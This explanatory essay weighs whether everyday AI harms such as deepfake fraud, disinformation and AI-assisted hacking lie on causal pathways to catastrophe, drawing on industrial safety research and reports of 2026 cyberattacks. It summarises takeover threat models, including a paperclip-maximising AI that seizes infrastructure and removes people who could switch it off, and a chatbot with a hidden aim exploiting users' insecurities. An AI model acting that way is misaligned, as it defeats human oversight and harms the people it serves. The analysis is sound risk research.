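# Which AI harms share causal pathways with catastrophic risk and which do not

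## What does it mean for an AI harm to share a causal pathway with a catastrophe?

Artificial intelligence (AI) already harms people. In deepfake fraud, for example, a criminal uses an AI model to copy the voice or face of somebody the victim trusts, such as a daughter or a finance director, and asks for money. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) lists deepfake fraud, privacy violations and discriminatory outputs among the harms that hurt people every day. Researchers also worry about far larger harms that have not happened, such as a pandemic engineered with a model's help or AI systems that nobody can switch off.

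Largely separate groups of researchers study everyday AI harms and AI catastrophes, but the harms themselves may have causes in common. A causal pathway is the chain of steps from a source of harm to the harm itself, and the pathways of two harms can overlap. If deepfake fraud, or whatever makes it easy, is a step toward a much larger disaster, then work against fraud may make that disaster less likely too. If it isn't, that work doesn't reduce the risk of the disaster, though the fraud matters just as much to the people it ruins.

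### How large is catastrophic?

A catastrophic risk is the chance of harm on a very large scale, but writers use different thresholds. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) gives the examples of "several million fatalities" or severe disruption of the global social and political order. Saeri and colleagues, who surveyed 272 experts, set the threshold at more than 1 million deaths, more than 100 billion dollars in losses, or intangible damage on the scale of a civilisation. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) sets it at about a tenth of the world's population affected, whether or not they die, provided humanity can eventually recover.

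These thresholds classify harms differently. Mass unemployment could affect a tenth of humanity, and so count under Grey and Segerie's definition, without meeting any threshold based on deaths. Deepfake fraud could in principle add up to more than 100 billion dollars over some years without killing anybody. Even the criteria within one definition may not be equivalent. Saeri and colleagues concede that a permanent authoritarian regime might belong closer to 100 million deaths than to the 1 million listed beside it in their scale.

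The estimated probability of a catastrophe also depends on how large an event must be to count as one, so anyone who asks whether a harm "leads to catastrophe" has to specify the threshold. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports a survey on whether AI will cause at least 50 deaths or 100 billion dollars in damage before the end of 2050. The median expert gave this a 62% chance, and the median superforecaster (a person with an unusually good record of predictions) gave it 70%. An earlier forecasting tournament used a much higher threshold, 800 million deaths, and produced far lower probabilities.

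Existential risk is a narrower term, meaning the chance of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. Size alone does not make a disaster existential. In *The Precipice* (2020), a Future of Life Institute podcast episode about his book of the same name, the philosopher Toby Ord says the Black Death killed between a quarter and a half of the people in Europe and perhaps one in ten worldwide. That may meet one definition of a global catastrophe, the death of 10% of the world's population, but civilisation did not collapse.

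An existential catastrophe does not have to kill everybody. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, Greaves (2023) includes a totalitarian regime that takes permanent control of the world, and a war or pandemic after which a small surviving population never rebuilds an advanced civilisation. Greaves points out that, under a definition based only on actual outcomes, nobody living through such a takeover could be certain that it qualified, since the regime might fall thirty years later. Because the loss must be permanent, a causal pathway to an existential catastrophe must include something that prevents recovery, which a pathway to a lesser catastrophe does not need.

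### How researchers think a catastrophe could happen

A threat model is a step-by-step account of how a particular catastrophe could come about. Five of them matter most for the everyday harms of AI:

- Mass-casualty weapons: a person or group uses AI to help design, make and release a biological, chemical or similar weapon.
- Attacks on infrastructure: attackers use AI to break into the computers that run electricity, water, hospitals or payments. How many people suffer depends heavily on the target.
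- Sudden loss of control: an AI system much more capable than people pursues aims that its developers did not intend, and acts before anybody can stop it.
- Gradual disempowerment: AI replaces people in the economy, the state and culture until they have little influence left.
- Seizure of power by a small group: a faction, a company or a government uses AI to take and keep control without the cooperation of the many people whom such a project used to need.

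Chin divides such accounts into a hazard (a potential source of harm), an event (the change of circumstances that releases it) and a consequence. For mass-casualty weapons, the hazard is a model with the relevant capabilities, the event is the release of the agent, and the consequence is mass injury and death. Chin then draws a flowchart of the intermediate steps in an example scenario. In the biological case, developers build and deploy an AI tool for biological design, and a malicious actor uses it to design an agent, then produces and releases it. The flowchart is useful mainly because it shows where a safeguard could go. Developers can limit what the tool can do, which acts early in the chain, and governments can prepare to contain an outbreak, which acts late.

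The method fits some threat models better than others. In environmental damage, no single event sets off the harm. For conflict between states, Chin's entry under "event" is that almost anything could be the trigger. The flowchart for sudden loss of control follows a work of fiction because, Chin explains, arguments for that threat rarely spell out the physical steps. Gradual loss of control involves many actors and feedback loops, so a linear sequence of steps doesn't capture it very well. Chin offers the stock market crash of 6 May 2010 as a historical analogy. One large sell order and the reactions of high-speed trading programs erased almost 1 trillion dollars of market value in under half an hour, but traders had taken years to hand the market over to such programs. Chin assigns no probabilities to the pathways, so the flowcharts show how a harm could unfold but not how likely it is.

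### Four kinds of link

People who say that an everyday harm and a catastrophe are connected can mean at least four different things. How reducing the harm affects the catastrophe depends on the kind of connection.

Suppose that a certain catastrophe needs three steps. Criminals imitate a manager's voice and talk a technician at a power company out of a password. With the password, attackers take over the control system of a national electricity grid. The blackout then lasts long enough to kill a million people. Let the first step have a probability of 0.5, the second a probability of 0.2 if the first has happened, and the third a probability of 0.1 if both of the others have. The probability of the whole chain is the product:

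0.5 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.01, or 1%.

**The harm is a step.** Voice fraud against power companies is part of this chain. If staff training halves the chance that the fraud works, the product becomes 0.25 × 0.2 × 0.1, and the probability of catastrophe falls to 0.5%. Halving the probability of either of the other steps would have the same effect.

That is the best case. Attackers who fail with a cloned voice may try something else, such as bribing an employee. If this restores half of the lost probability, the first probability falls only to 0.375 and the total to 0.75%. The training may also stop only clumsy criminals, who would never have managed to take over a grid. The remaining attackers would then be more skilled on average, so the second probability would double to 0.4 and the total would be 0.25 × 0.4 × 0.1, or 1% again. The catastrophe would be as likely as before, even with half as many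 frauds. To judge whether preventing a harm reduces catastrophic risk, we therefore need to know which attackers would still succeed at that step, as well as whether the harm is on the pathway.

**The harm and the catastrophe have a common cause.** Suppose an AI company releases a voice-cloning tool without any restrictions. Thieves use it to rob pensioners, and other criminals use it to get the technician's password. The thefts from pensioners don't contribute to the blackout, so if banks halved them by holding suspicious transfers for a day, the chance of catastrophe would stay at 1%. If the company restricted the tool so that the password theft became half as likely, the chance of catastrophe would fall to 0.5%, and fewer pensioners would lose their savings.

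By-products can still be good evidence. Suppose for simplicity that the password theft happens exactly when such a tool circulates freely, and that a wave of thefts from pensioners occurs with probability 0.8 if the tool is circulating and 0.1 if it isn't. An observer who sees the wave should raise the probability that the tool is circulating from 0.5 to about 0.89, and the probability of the catastrophe from 1% to about 1.8%. But suppressing the wave would not reduce the risk to the grid.

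A correlation between two events doesn't show that preventing one would make the other less likely. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *On the difference between x-risks and x-risk factors*, notes that if Y raises the probability of X, then X must also raise the probability of Y, since both statements are equivalent to Pr(X,Y) > Pr(X)Pr(Y). The post takes this as a reason to doubt that a risk differs much from a factor behind it. The algebra is correct, but it only describes how observing one event should change an observer's expectation of the other. Prevention can be asymmetric, because preventing Y may make X less likely even when preventing X has no effect on Y.

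**The harm is a risk factor.** A risk factor is a condition that is not itself a catastrophe but makes one more likely or weakens the response to it. Imagine that years of deepfake fraud have taught people to ignore unexpected calls and recorded warnings, so many disregard emergency instructions during the blackout. The fraud makes the last step of the attack more likely without being a step itself. If that step would have a probability of only 0.08 in a more trusting society, then removing the distrust lowers the probability of catastrophe to 0.8%, and halving the distrust lowers it to roughly 0.9%. This is a smaller reduction than halving the probability of a step would bring, but the same distrust might also hamper the response to a pandemic or a war scare, so reducing it could help there too.

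**Only the safeguard is shared.** In this case neither harm contributes to the other, and they may have no common cause, but one measure works against both. An AI company that checks who its customers are and monitors for misuse may turn away a fraudster, and also someone who wants help with a pathogen. Reducing fraud through these checks may therefore also lower the risk from pathogens, whereas reducing it by having banks delay payments does not. The size of the reduction depends on transfer, the extent to which a safeguard against one harm also reduces another. Suppose the risk of a biological catastrophe is 1%. If the checks stop half of the people who would have taken the first step, the risk falls to 0.5%. If those people run a freely downloadable model on their own computers, the checks don't reach them and the risk stays at 1%.

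A single harm can have several of these relations to a catastrophe at once, as deepfake fraud does here. The relation can also depend on how the harm is described. Narrowing "voice fraud" to "voice fraud against pensioners", for example, leaves out the fraud that is a step towards the blackout.

### Ord's risk factors

Much of the argument that today's AI matters for existential risk relies on the idea of a risk factor, which Ord explained at length in an interview with Wiblin, Koehler and Harris (2020), *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures*. People usually divide existential risk by its direct source, such as asteroids, pandemics, nuclear weapons or AI. Ord proposed a second way to divide it, which is to take any condition in the world, ask "What if you didn't have it?", and estimate how far the total risk would fall.

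Ord's main example is war between great powers. Ord estimated the total existential risk over the next century at about one in six, and guessed that it would be about a tenth lower in a world certain to avoid such a war. By these figures, the threat of war adds about a one in sixty chance of existential catastrophe, well above the whole risk from asteroids. The test measures risks and risk factors in the same unit, so one can compare them directly.

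However, the answers do not add up to the total, because the factors overlap. The same is true in the blackout example, where halving one step removes half a percentage point and then halving a second step removes only another quarter of a point.

Ord was also sceptical of stories in which two unlikely disasters combine, since two independent events that each have a one-in-a-hundred chance coincide only once in ten thousand cases. In the interview, Ord put the chance that a natural pandemic ends humanity this century at about one in 10,000, and tentatively supposed a one-in-twenty chance of extreme climate change that would multiply such a risk by ten. On these figures, the average pandemic risk rises from 1 to about 1.45 in 10,000, a very small absolute increase. A factor that made a 10% risk a tenth larger would add a whole percentage point. Arden Koehler, one of the interviewers, concluded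 that a risk factor matters mostly through the largest risks it affects, and Ord agreed. Ord acknowledged that others, including researchers at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, think climate change is a much bigger danger for such indirect reasons, and that nobody had yet seriously challenged these rough calculations.

Almost everything that people value in a society, such as good schools, plausibly lowers existential risk a little. Ord himself called this "a dangerous observation" because once such things count as work on existential risk, people can relabel whatever they already wanted to do and put less effort into neglected and specific dangers. The same caution applies to AI harms. It is easy to claim that a harm is a risk factor, but the claim is not very informative until somebody estimates how large the effect is.

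### A map from existing AI to existential risk

Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022), in *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, applied Ord's notion to AI already in use, such as the recommender systems that choose what people see on social media. Their diagram uses arrows to show proposed causes, with existing AI on one side and existential risks on the other, including nuclear war, pandemics, climate change and a future AI whose aims conflict with humanity's. AI's effects on power and information are in the middle. These include effects on cybersecurity, on social media, and on relations between states, between states and corporations, and between states and their citizens.

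In one causal chain, companies tune their feeds to hold attention, which favours angry and divisive material. Voters grow more polarised, the politicians they elect refuse to compromise, and laws against large dangers fail to pass. This chain can also lead to pandemics, since people who believe conspiracy theories are less likely to accept quarantine or vaccination. In another chain, states that see AI as a race may skimp on safety, divert money and attention from addressing other dangers, and in the worst case drift towards a war with nuclear or biological weapons. Surveillance contributes more directly, by making a stable repressive regime easier to maintain.

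Nearly all of these arrows describe risk factors in Ord's sense, but a few do not. For example, the arrow for people who use AI to design a pathogen runs directly from AI to biological risk, and it represents a step in the sense used in the blackout example.

Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen draw no direct arrow from cybersecurity to any existential risk and connect them only through tension between states, but Chin treats AI-assisted cyberattacks as a catastrophic pathway of their own. They probably differ partly because existential risk is a higher threshold than catastrophic risk. An attack that cripples a country's infrastructure might kill enough people to count as catastrophic, but it is much harder to see how it alone would permanently end humanity's prospects.

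The diagram consists of hypotheses. The paper supports the individual arrows with documented trends and argument, but it assigns them no probabilities and leaves numerical estimates to future work. It suggests that relations between states deserve special attention, because tension between states affects five of the six sources of risk in the diagram, but it calls deductions of this sort "speculative at best". That caution is justified, because the diagram does not show how strong each arrow is, and a node with five weak arrows may matter less than a node with one strong arrow. The paper also sets aside nearly all the ways AI could lower existential risk, so it cannot establish whether existing AI raises the total on balance.

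Long causal chains, like the one from a news feed to a failed law, raise the question of how indirect a link can be and still count. Greaves discusses an extreme case in which someone helps a stranger across the road, the short delay changes which people are later born, and one of them founds a permanent tyranny a century later. In a sense, the kind act caused the catastrophe. Greaves suggests that anyone who finds this too odd could require a causal chain to be predictable, or to survive small changes in the starting conditions. This requirement works well for everyday AI harms. False rumours about vaccines meet it because they would weaken the response to most serious pandemics, whichever virus came and whoever spread the rumours. A deepfake scam that happens to bankrupt the one virologist who would have found the cure does not meet it, because the link depends on who happened to be scammed.

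## Do many small harms lead to large ones?

Safety engineers have long used records of workplace injuries and deaths to argue over whether reducing small harms also reduces disasters, and many now doubt that it does. Some AI researchers nevertheless think that common small harms, such as stolen pensions and false rumours, could weaken a society until it collapses. They propose a different mechanism, so the evidence from workplaces only partly applies to their argument.

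### The safety triangle

In 1931 Herbert Heinrich, a pioneer of industrial safety, used insurance records to argue that a serious accident usually follows a much larger number of mild ones. For every accident with a major injury, he counted 29 with minor injuries and 300 with no injury. Safety managers draw these numbers as a triangle with the major injury at the top. Yorio and Moore (2018), in *Examining Factors that Influence the Existence of Heinrich's Safety Triangle*, report that Heinrich analysed about 50,000 incidents. The original data are not available, so nobody can check the ratio.

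By itself, the triangle only shows how common each kind of accident is. In 1966 Frank Bird used it to go further and argue that minor and major accidents have similar causes, and that luck decides how badly somebody gets hurt, according to *The Things That Hurt People Are Not the Same as the Things …* (2024), a study of construction accidents. If so, a company that halves its minor injuries can expect to halve its deaths too. Many companies built their safety programmes on this belief.

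National statistics don't fit well with the idea that many small harms lead to large ones. Over 15 years, the rate of non-fatal injuries in American workplaces fell by 51%, but the rate of deaths fell by only 25.5%. Martin and Black (2015), in *Preventing Serious Injuries & Fatalities*, tried to find out why. They collected accounts of injuries and near misses in 2008 and 2009 from seven multinational companies, in businesses such as mining, shipping and oil extraction. For each case, they asked whether the same situation, if repeated, could realistically have ended in a death or a life-altering injury. One worker may break a foot by stepping on a rock in the car park, and another may break a foot when a forklift drives over it. The injuries look identical in an official log, but only the second worker came close to dying.

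By this test, 21% of the reported cases had serious potential. Martin and Black then compared the causes of 55 cases with serious potential and 35 without it. Failures of life-saving rules, such as those for working at height or for locking off a machine before repairing it, accounted for 42% of the serious-potential cases and none of the others. Human factors unrelated to those rules, such as ordinary carelessness, accounted for 11% of the serious-potential cases and 74% of the others.

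Suppose a company has 1,000 reported injuries and matches the average, so 210 could have been serious or fatal and 790 could not. It buys better gloves and non-slip mats, which halve the 790 to 395. Total injuries fall by 39.5% to 605, but the 210 potentially serious ones remain. If one in a hundred of those is fatal, the company should still expect about two deaths. Halving the 210 instead would prevent about one of those deaths but lower the total by only 10.5%, so a manager whose bonus depends on reducing the total would earn more by buying the gloves and mats.

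The samples in this comparison of causes are small, however, and Martin and Black gave each case only one cause, so a case with both a broken rule and a careless worker was counted under only one of them. The contrast may also result partly from how life-saving rules are defined. They cover work that can kill, so a case in which one failed is almost certain to have serious potential. The pattern was similar in a larger analysis of 457 cases, where 114 of the 126 injuries that involved work such as driving mobile equipment, standing at a height or passing under a suspended load had serious potential.

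Martin and Black also left out fires and explosions that killed several people at once, because they wanted to understand single deaths. They recommended that later studies include such disasters. The exclusion is the most important gap for anyone interested in catastrophe, since the study can't show whether the causes of one death resemble the causes of fifteen or a million.

The construction study used a stricter method but covered only 38 cases. Its panel of safety experts judged which causes were present without knowing how each accident had ended. A direct control (a physical safeguard that works even if somebody makes a mistake) was missing or insufficient in all 13 serious accidents but in only one of the 13 minor ones. Human factors did not differ significantly. Workers had grown too comfortable with the risk in 77% of the serious cases and 85% of the minor ones. This suggests that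 Martin and Black's one-cause rule exaggerated the contrast in human factors. It also suggests that people make similar mistakes before both kinds of accident, and that whether a mistake kills them often depends on the physical safeguard.

### What minor accidents can predict

The best evidence for the triangle comes from American mines. Using records from 2000 to 2012, Yorio and Moore compared incidents at more than 25,000 mines in one year with deaths at the same mines in the next. Mines with more minor incidents were more likely to have a death the following year. As the triangle implies, an additional severe injury was associated with a larger increase in the probability of a death than an additional mild one, but this pattern depended on how the researchers classified severity. *Heinrich Revisited* (2020), a later analysis of mine data, also found that less severe incidents can predict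 deaths, with significant caveats.

These results are compatible with Martin and Black's. A mine with careless supervisors may have both more sprained ankles and more fatal roof falls, so the sprains are a warning about the roof. But preventing sprains with sturdier boots would not make the roof safer, just as preventing the thefts from pensioners in the blackout example would not remove the larger danger. Better supervisors might make both kinds of accident less likely.

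What small accidents can teach us about large ones seems to depend more on the type of hazard than on the size of the injury. *The Things That Hurt People* cites research by Bellamy that compared fatal and non-fatal Dutch accidents involving the same hazard. Every cause of the fatal accidents also appeared in the non-fatal ones, though in different proportions. In explosions, for example, ventilation had failed in 36% of the fatal accidents and 13% of the non-fatal ones. Engineers can therefore learn about large explosions from small ones, but they would learn very little about them from back strains.

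BP's managers overlooked this distinction at their oil refinery in Texas City. On 23 March 2005, operators were restarting a unit that raises the octane of petrol, and they let a tower overfill with flammable liquid. A faulty gauge showed the level below nine feet and falling while it was climbing to 158 feet. Liquid and vapour burst from a drum that vented straight into the open air, and an idling truck ignited the vapour. The explosions killed 15 people and injured 180.

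The U.S. Chemical Safety Board (2007) concluded that BP's executives had relied too heavily on injury statistics to judge the safety of their plants. Managers tried to make the refinery safer between 2002 and 2005, but they concentrated on slips, trips, falls and vehicle accidents while the safety of the refining process itself grew worse. An independent panel reached a similar conclusion, which the U.S. Department of Energy (2007) summarised as a finding that BP's use of personal injury rates had created false confidence that the company was dealing with the risk of a major accident.

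Yet the refinery had also had small accidents similar to the one in 2005. Flammable vapour had escaped from the same drum eight known times, and the refinery investigated only three of those releases. Almost every start-up of the unit since 2000 had involved abnormally high liquid levels, and BP investigated none of those start-ups. If an engine had been running nearby, one of the earlier releases might have ended as the 2005 release did.

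An AI company could repeat the mistake if it saw its models give fewer rude or biased answers each year and concluded that they had also become less likely to help somebody build a weapon. In *Unsafe at any AUC*, which applies the lessons of industrial disasters to AI, Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) give a related warning that a model's good scores on tests of fairness or safety don't establish that the whole system around it is safe. The danger also depends on the people, incentives and other software the model interacts with.

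### How small AI harms could accumulate

The triangle research treats injuries as separate events. This is reasonable for most injuries, since one worker's sprained ankle doesn't make a colleague more likely to fall off a ladder. But harms from AI may make one another worse. If deepfakes make people distrust the news, a later financial panic may be harder to calm, and the panic may leave less money to defend hospitals against hackers.

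*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) bases a general account on interactions of this sort. It first describes the more familiar *decisive hypothesis*, in which an artificial superintelligence, an AI that surpasses human abilities, abruptly causes human extinction or a permanent decline. The standard example is a system whose only goal is to make paperclips. It takes over computers, factories and power stations because they help it make paperclips, and it removes the people who might switch it off.

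According to the *accumulative hypothesis*, small, local disruptions from many different AI systems combine and gradually weaken the systems that societies depend on, until a triggering event causes a collapse from which societies cannot recover. None of the AI systems needs to be superintelligent for this to happen.

Kasirzadeh describes the process in four stages, which a financial market can illustrate. It starts with a *perturbation*, such as a small pricing error by a trading program. The effect *spreads* when other programs react to the price by selling. A *cascade* follows if each round of sales lowers prices enough to force more sales. If the losses pass a critical threshold, the market *transitions* to a different state, such as one in which banks stop lending to each other. Kasirzadeh compares this to a glass that holds under increasing pressure and then suddenly shatters. Under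 the accumulative hypothesis, the same process happens across economies, governments and armed forces together.

A fictional scenario set in 2040 shows how many small harms might lead to a catastrophe. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of pre-2025 jobs, and the richest 0.1% of people control over 70% of the world's wealth. Deepfakes and tailored propaganda have made rational public debate almost impossible. Criminals use hijacked household devices to attack infrastructure, and both democracies and dictatorships keep their citizens under constant surveillance. Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents at once. Already unstable markets crash, and riots break out. Years of disinformation have left people so divided that governments struggle to restore order. Governments are also too preoccupied with their own crises to coordinate a response, and regional conflicts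 grow into larger wars.

Most of the harms in this story are risk factors, because they worsen the response to the blackout without causing the blackout itself. Distrust and economic fragility have clear roles once the power fails. Surveillance and rights violations are part of the background, but Kasirzadeh describes no specific way in which they worsen the blackout. AI-designed pathogens are also in the background but play no part in the collapse.

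The scenario's trigger is also too large to illustrate the hypothesis well. Kasirzadeh writes that a "modest perturbation" could bring down a sufficiently fragile society, but the trigger is simultaneous blackouts on three continents, which might kill more than a million people even in a healthy society. A better illustration would be a trigger that brings down a weakened society but not a healthy one.

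### When accumulation would matter

Whether accumulating harm leads to collapse depends on how fast it arrives, how fast people repair it and how much a society can bear. Suppose, with invented numbers, that AI harms add 10 units of damage to a country's institutions each year, and that the country repairs a fifth of the total damage each year. Damage builds up at first but levels off at 50 units, where yearly repair equals the 10 units added. If the country collapses only above 60 units, these harms could continue indefinitely without causing collapse.

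However, a sudden shock worth 20 units, such as a large cyberattack, would take the damage to 70 and cause a collapse. If the country had halved the yearly harms, damage would have levelled off at 25, and the same shock would have raised it only to 45. In this case, reducing small harms would have prevented the catastrophe.

Halving the small harms would not change the outcome if the country's threshold for collapse were 100 units or 40. It would survive the shock in the first case and collapse in the second. The rate of repair also matters. Suppose distrust makes it harder to pass laws and fund public services, so that the country repairs only 15% of the damage each year. Damage then climbs towards 67 units, and a country with a threshold of 60 collapses even without a shock. The earlier example of a company with 1,000 injuries rests on the assumption that nothing like this happens, and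 that the 790 milder injuries have no effect on the 210 dangerous ones. If AI harms do slow repair in this way, the industrial findings are a poor guide to them.

Kasirzadeh measures none of these quantities for a real society, and leaves the thresholds to future research. This makes the hypothesis very hard to test, since a society that has survived any number of AI harms may not have reached its threshold yet. To the objection that the model is too complex to be useful, Kasirzadeh replies that the complexity is an advantage, because the world contains such interactions and a simple story about an AI that makes paperclips leaves them out. That is a good reason to study the interactions, which Kasirzadeh proposes to do through computer simulations and monitoring, but it is not yet evidence that any society is close to a threshold. Kasirzadeh also sees no inherent reason to think the accumulative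 hypothesis less plausible than the decisive one, but without a probability for either, readers can infer little from this about how worried to be.

An existential catastrophe must also be permanent, and humanity has survived the collapse of past civilisations. Kasirzadeh answers that the modern world is much more tightly connected, citing COVID-19, which began in one region and soon disrupted economies and supply chains everywhere. This explains how a collapse could become global, but not why the survivors could not rebuild over the following centuries. The economies that the pandemic disrupted did recover. Kasirzadeh also allows for a weaker hypothesis, that accumulating harms lead to a catastrophe that need not be existential. This is easier to defend because it requires only that recovery come too late for a very large number of people.

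### What social media can teach

Social media offers a partial test, because researchers have studied its effects on users for many years. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (Li, Jiang and Liu, 2026) argues that safety researchers are prone to *trajectory neglect*. They look for vivid catastrophes or single unacceptable answers, and so underestimate harms that depend on a long history of use. Such harms are hard to see because no one moment attracts attention. When an isolated user relies on a chatbot, it is also hard to tell whether the chatbot caused the isolation or the isolation led the user to the chatbot. And measuring a slow change in somebody's judgement is much harder than checking whether an answer contains a dangerous instruction.

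Li and colleagues draw on studies of feedback, including one in which users who received approval for expressing moral outrage went on to express more of it. Each post may comply with a platform's rules even if the sequence makes a person angrier in public or narrows what that person sees. This feedback loop could be tighter with a chatbot, because a social media feed mostly chooses among existing posts, while a chatbot writes a new reply for one person, interprets what that person confides and may remember it the next day.

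One example is a user who keeps quarrelling with other people. The chatbot's agreeable replies encourage the user to come back and share more private details, which reveal the user's insecurities. A system with a hidden commercial aim could then exploit those insecurities. A reviewer who read the replies one at a time might approve many of them.

The evidence for the whole loop is thin, as Li and colleagues acknowledge. In a three-week experiment that they cite, repeated use of a flattering chatbot left people less satisfied with their real-world social interactions. A four-week experiment found no significant differences in outcomes between several ways of using a chatbot. People who chose to use the chatbot more did fare worse, but they may have used it more because they were already struggling. Research on social media also gives reasons for caution, since heavier use goes with better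 moods for some adolescents, worse moods for others and no change for the rest. Li and colleagues therefore use social media as a guide to what researchers should measure in AI, without assuming that the two technologies have the same effects.

Li and colleagues also describe a different kind of accumulation from Kasirzadeh's. Harm may build up in a great many individual users without weakening a country's ability to survive a shock. To support the accumulative hypothesis, researchers would have to show that changes in users do lasting damage to institutions, for example by making voters reject accurate warnings. Li and colleagues do not claim this. They say that low-visibility harms may still be significant, but they decline to rank them with existential threats.

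### Drifting into danger

Small harms could also matter because people get used to them. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023), in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, argue that ignoring ongoing harms "normalizes them" and could lead society to "drift into danger", a phrase from the safety researcher Jens Rasmussen. They list concentrated power, disinformation, cyberattacks and automation as problems that already do harm and that AI could make catastrophic. They conclude that people who want to prevent existential catastrophes should not work only on the most direct threats.

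Drift is a familiar process in industrial accidents. Staff under pressure skip a precaution, and nothing bad happens. The shortcut becomes normal practice, and the next one goes a little further. Each change is small, so nobody decides to accept the total risk. Kroll and colleagues discuss the best-known case, the explosion of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. Some people working on the shuttle knew that a rubber seal could fail, but the organisation had come to treat such warnings as acceptable. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this the "normalization of deviance".

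The same thing happened in Texas City, where the Chemical Safety Board found that operators routinely departed from the start-up procedure and supervisors signed off equipment checks as complete despite knowing about faults. Budget cuts added to the danger. In 1999, BP ordered a 25% cut in fixed spending at its refineries. Texas City then halved the number of control-room operators for that part of the plant and reduced training. In 2004, BP's executives challenged the refineries to cut their budgets by another 25%.

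Hendrycks and colleagues describe how a similar decline might happen in AI. Companies racing to release products spend less on information security, someone leaks a powerful model, and people with harmful aims get hold of it. Because information security protects against many kinds of misuse, weakening it could increase both everyday crime and catastrophic misuse.

There is good evidence that drift happens within organisations, but much less that it carries over from one danger to another. At Texas City, managers' efforts to prevent slips and falls did not stop the drift towards an explosion. The construction study found overfamiliarity with risk before both minor and serious accidents, which suggests that it contributes to accidents in general but doesn't determine which are fatal. Hendrycks and colleagues offer no data on whether tolerating today's AI harms leads people to tolerate much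 larger ones. This seems likely when the same people neglect the same safeguard. A company that regularly releases models before finishing their tests will get used to doing so, whatever the tests are for. It is harder to see why a country that tolerates deepfake scams would become careless about nuclear weapons.

### What would make an AI incident a precursor?

The industrial research suggests that investigators should sort incidents by potential as well as actual harm. Martin and Black define a precursor as a high-risk situation where controls are absent, ineffective or ignored, and that will cause a serious or fatal injury if it continues. Precursors are often visible before anybody gets hurt. Martin and Black judged that interviews or observation could have revealed them in 87% of the 55 serious-potential cases.

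An AI precursor is an incident that could realistically have ended in a catastrophe. A cloned voice that tricks a pensioner out of her savings is not a precursor to a national blackout, because criminals could repeat the fraud a million times, with different victims and better luck, without causing one. Suppose a criminal uses a cloned voice to get a control-room password from a technician at a power company, but only steals some customers' card numbers. The loss may be smaller than the pensioner's, but the incident is a precursor because only the criminal's lack of interest in the grid prevented something far worse.

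Precursors differ in how close they come to catastrophe. In the earlier example of an attack on a grid, the theft of a password left two further steps with probabilities of 0.2 and 0.1, so the chance of a catastrophic blackout after the theft was 2%. If the company also required an engineer on site to approve every shutdown, and this lowered the 0.2 to 0.01, the chance after the same theft would be only 0.1%. The most important facts for investigators are therefore which safeguards remained and whether they would have worked, and a report that records only the stolen card numbers omits them.

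Safety engineers can judge which incidents were close calls more consistently than AI researchers can. In construction, they use physical energy to measure danger. At about 1,500 joules, roughly the energy of a 15-kilogram toolbox that falls ten metres, a serious injury or death becomes the most likely outcome. AI has no comparable unit. A model's abilities and its access to important systems are reasonable substitutes, but no AI catastrophe has occurred to check them against. Investigators therefore have to rely on threat models, and people who disagree about the threat models will disagree about which incidents were close calls.

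They may also look for the wrong kind of failure. Kroll and colleagues stress that accidents can happen even when every component works as its designers intended, because of how the components interact. If two AI systems each follow their instructions and together cut off a hospital's supplies, neither has malfunctioned, but the incident may still be a precursor to a larger failure. Kroll and colleagues do not take this as support for the decisive hypothesis. They reject the idea of AI as a disaster in itself, and think that attention to hypothetical future systems distracts from how real ones fail.

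A change in how quickly societies recover would be a useful sign of the slow weakening that Kasirzadeh describes, which no single incident of this kind would reveal. If hospitals, payment systems or public trust took longer to recover after each of several similar disruptions, small harms that a country had absorbed for years could begin to accumulate.

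## Does today's AI-assisted hacking lead towards catastrophe?

AI developers already test their models for hacking ability because they regard it as a possible route to catastrophe. Chin notes that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, counts advanced cyberattacks, mass-casualty weapons and autonomous behaviour among the threats on which there is consensus. Yet the AI-assisted attacks reported so far have mostly exposed personal or secret data, a much smaller harm than a million deaths. To cause a catastrophe, attackers would have to complete further steps after the break-in, and those steps differ for a long blackout, a war and the theft of an AI model.

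### The attacks of autumn 2026

On 24 November 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned in *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* that AI-assisted attacks had risen markedly since September. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, explains that the attackers use "agentic offensive frameworks", programs that security testers originally designed to find weaknesses in systems they had permission to attack. A person gives the program a goal, and an AI model splits it into steps and carries them out, often against many targets at once, using the result of each step to choose the next.

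Japan has published the clearest numbers. Companies there must report leaks of personal data to a government commission. The commission received 303 reports of unauthorised access in the whole of September, according to Xinhua's *Personal data of cumulative 260 mln people compromised in Japan since April* (2026), and 830 in the first 16 days of October, according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026). The daily rate therefore rose about fivefold, from 10 to 52. Of the 830 incidents, 588 affected fewer than 100,000 people each and four affected more than 10 million.

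These figures exclude financial and telecommunications firms, so they miss some attacks. They may also overstate the number of separate attacks, because one break-in at a cloud provider can lead many of its customers to file reports. Nippon.com attributes many of the breaches to AI tools but gives no count, and some of the rise may have other causes.

On 5 December, the US Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) warned that hackers had used AI against "multiple critical infrastructure sectors, including government and law enforcement" since at least October (Skinner, 2026, *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*). Attackers had also used one framework, ARTEX, against energy and healthcare organisations, among others, since at least August. The FBI named no victims. Another US agency, which protects infrastructure, said it had responded to "numerous incidents",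 but *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using Autonomous AI to Attack Government* (The Hacker News, 2026) notes that the agency gave no count and did not separate failed attempts from break-ins. These warnings don't show whether an attacker came close to shutting down a power station, for example.

Two campaigns by groups linked to China give a better idea of the scale. In one, AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision) tried to sign in to the cloud accounts of more than 2,250 organisations. In several cases, the group gained privileged access less than three hours after first targeting an organisation. In the other campaign, attackers targeted more than 200 organisations, including foreign ministries on several continents, and planted malicious software at nine of them.

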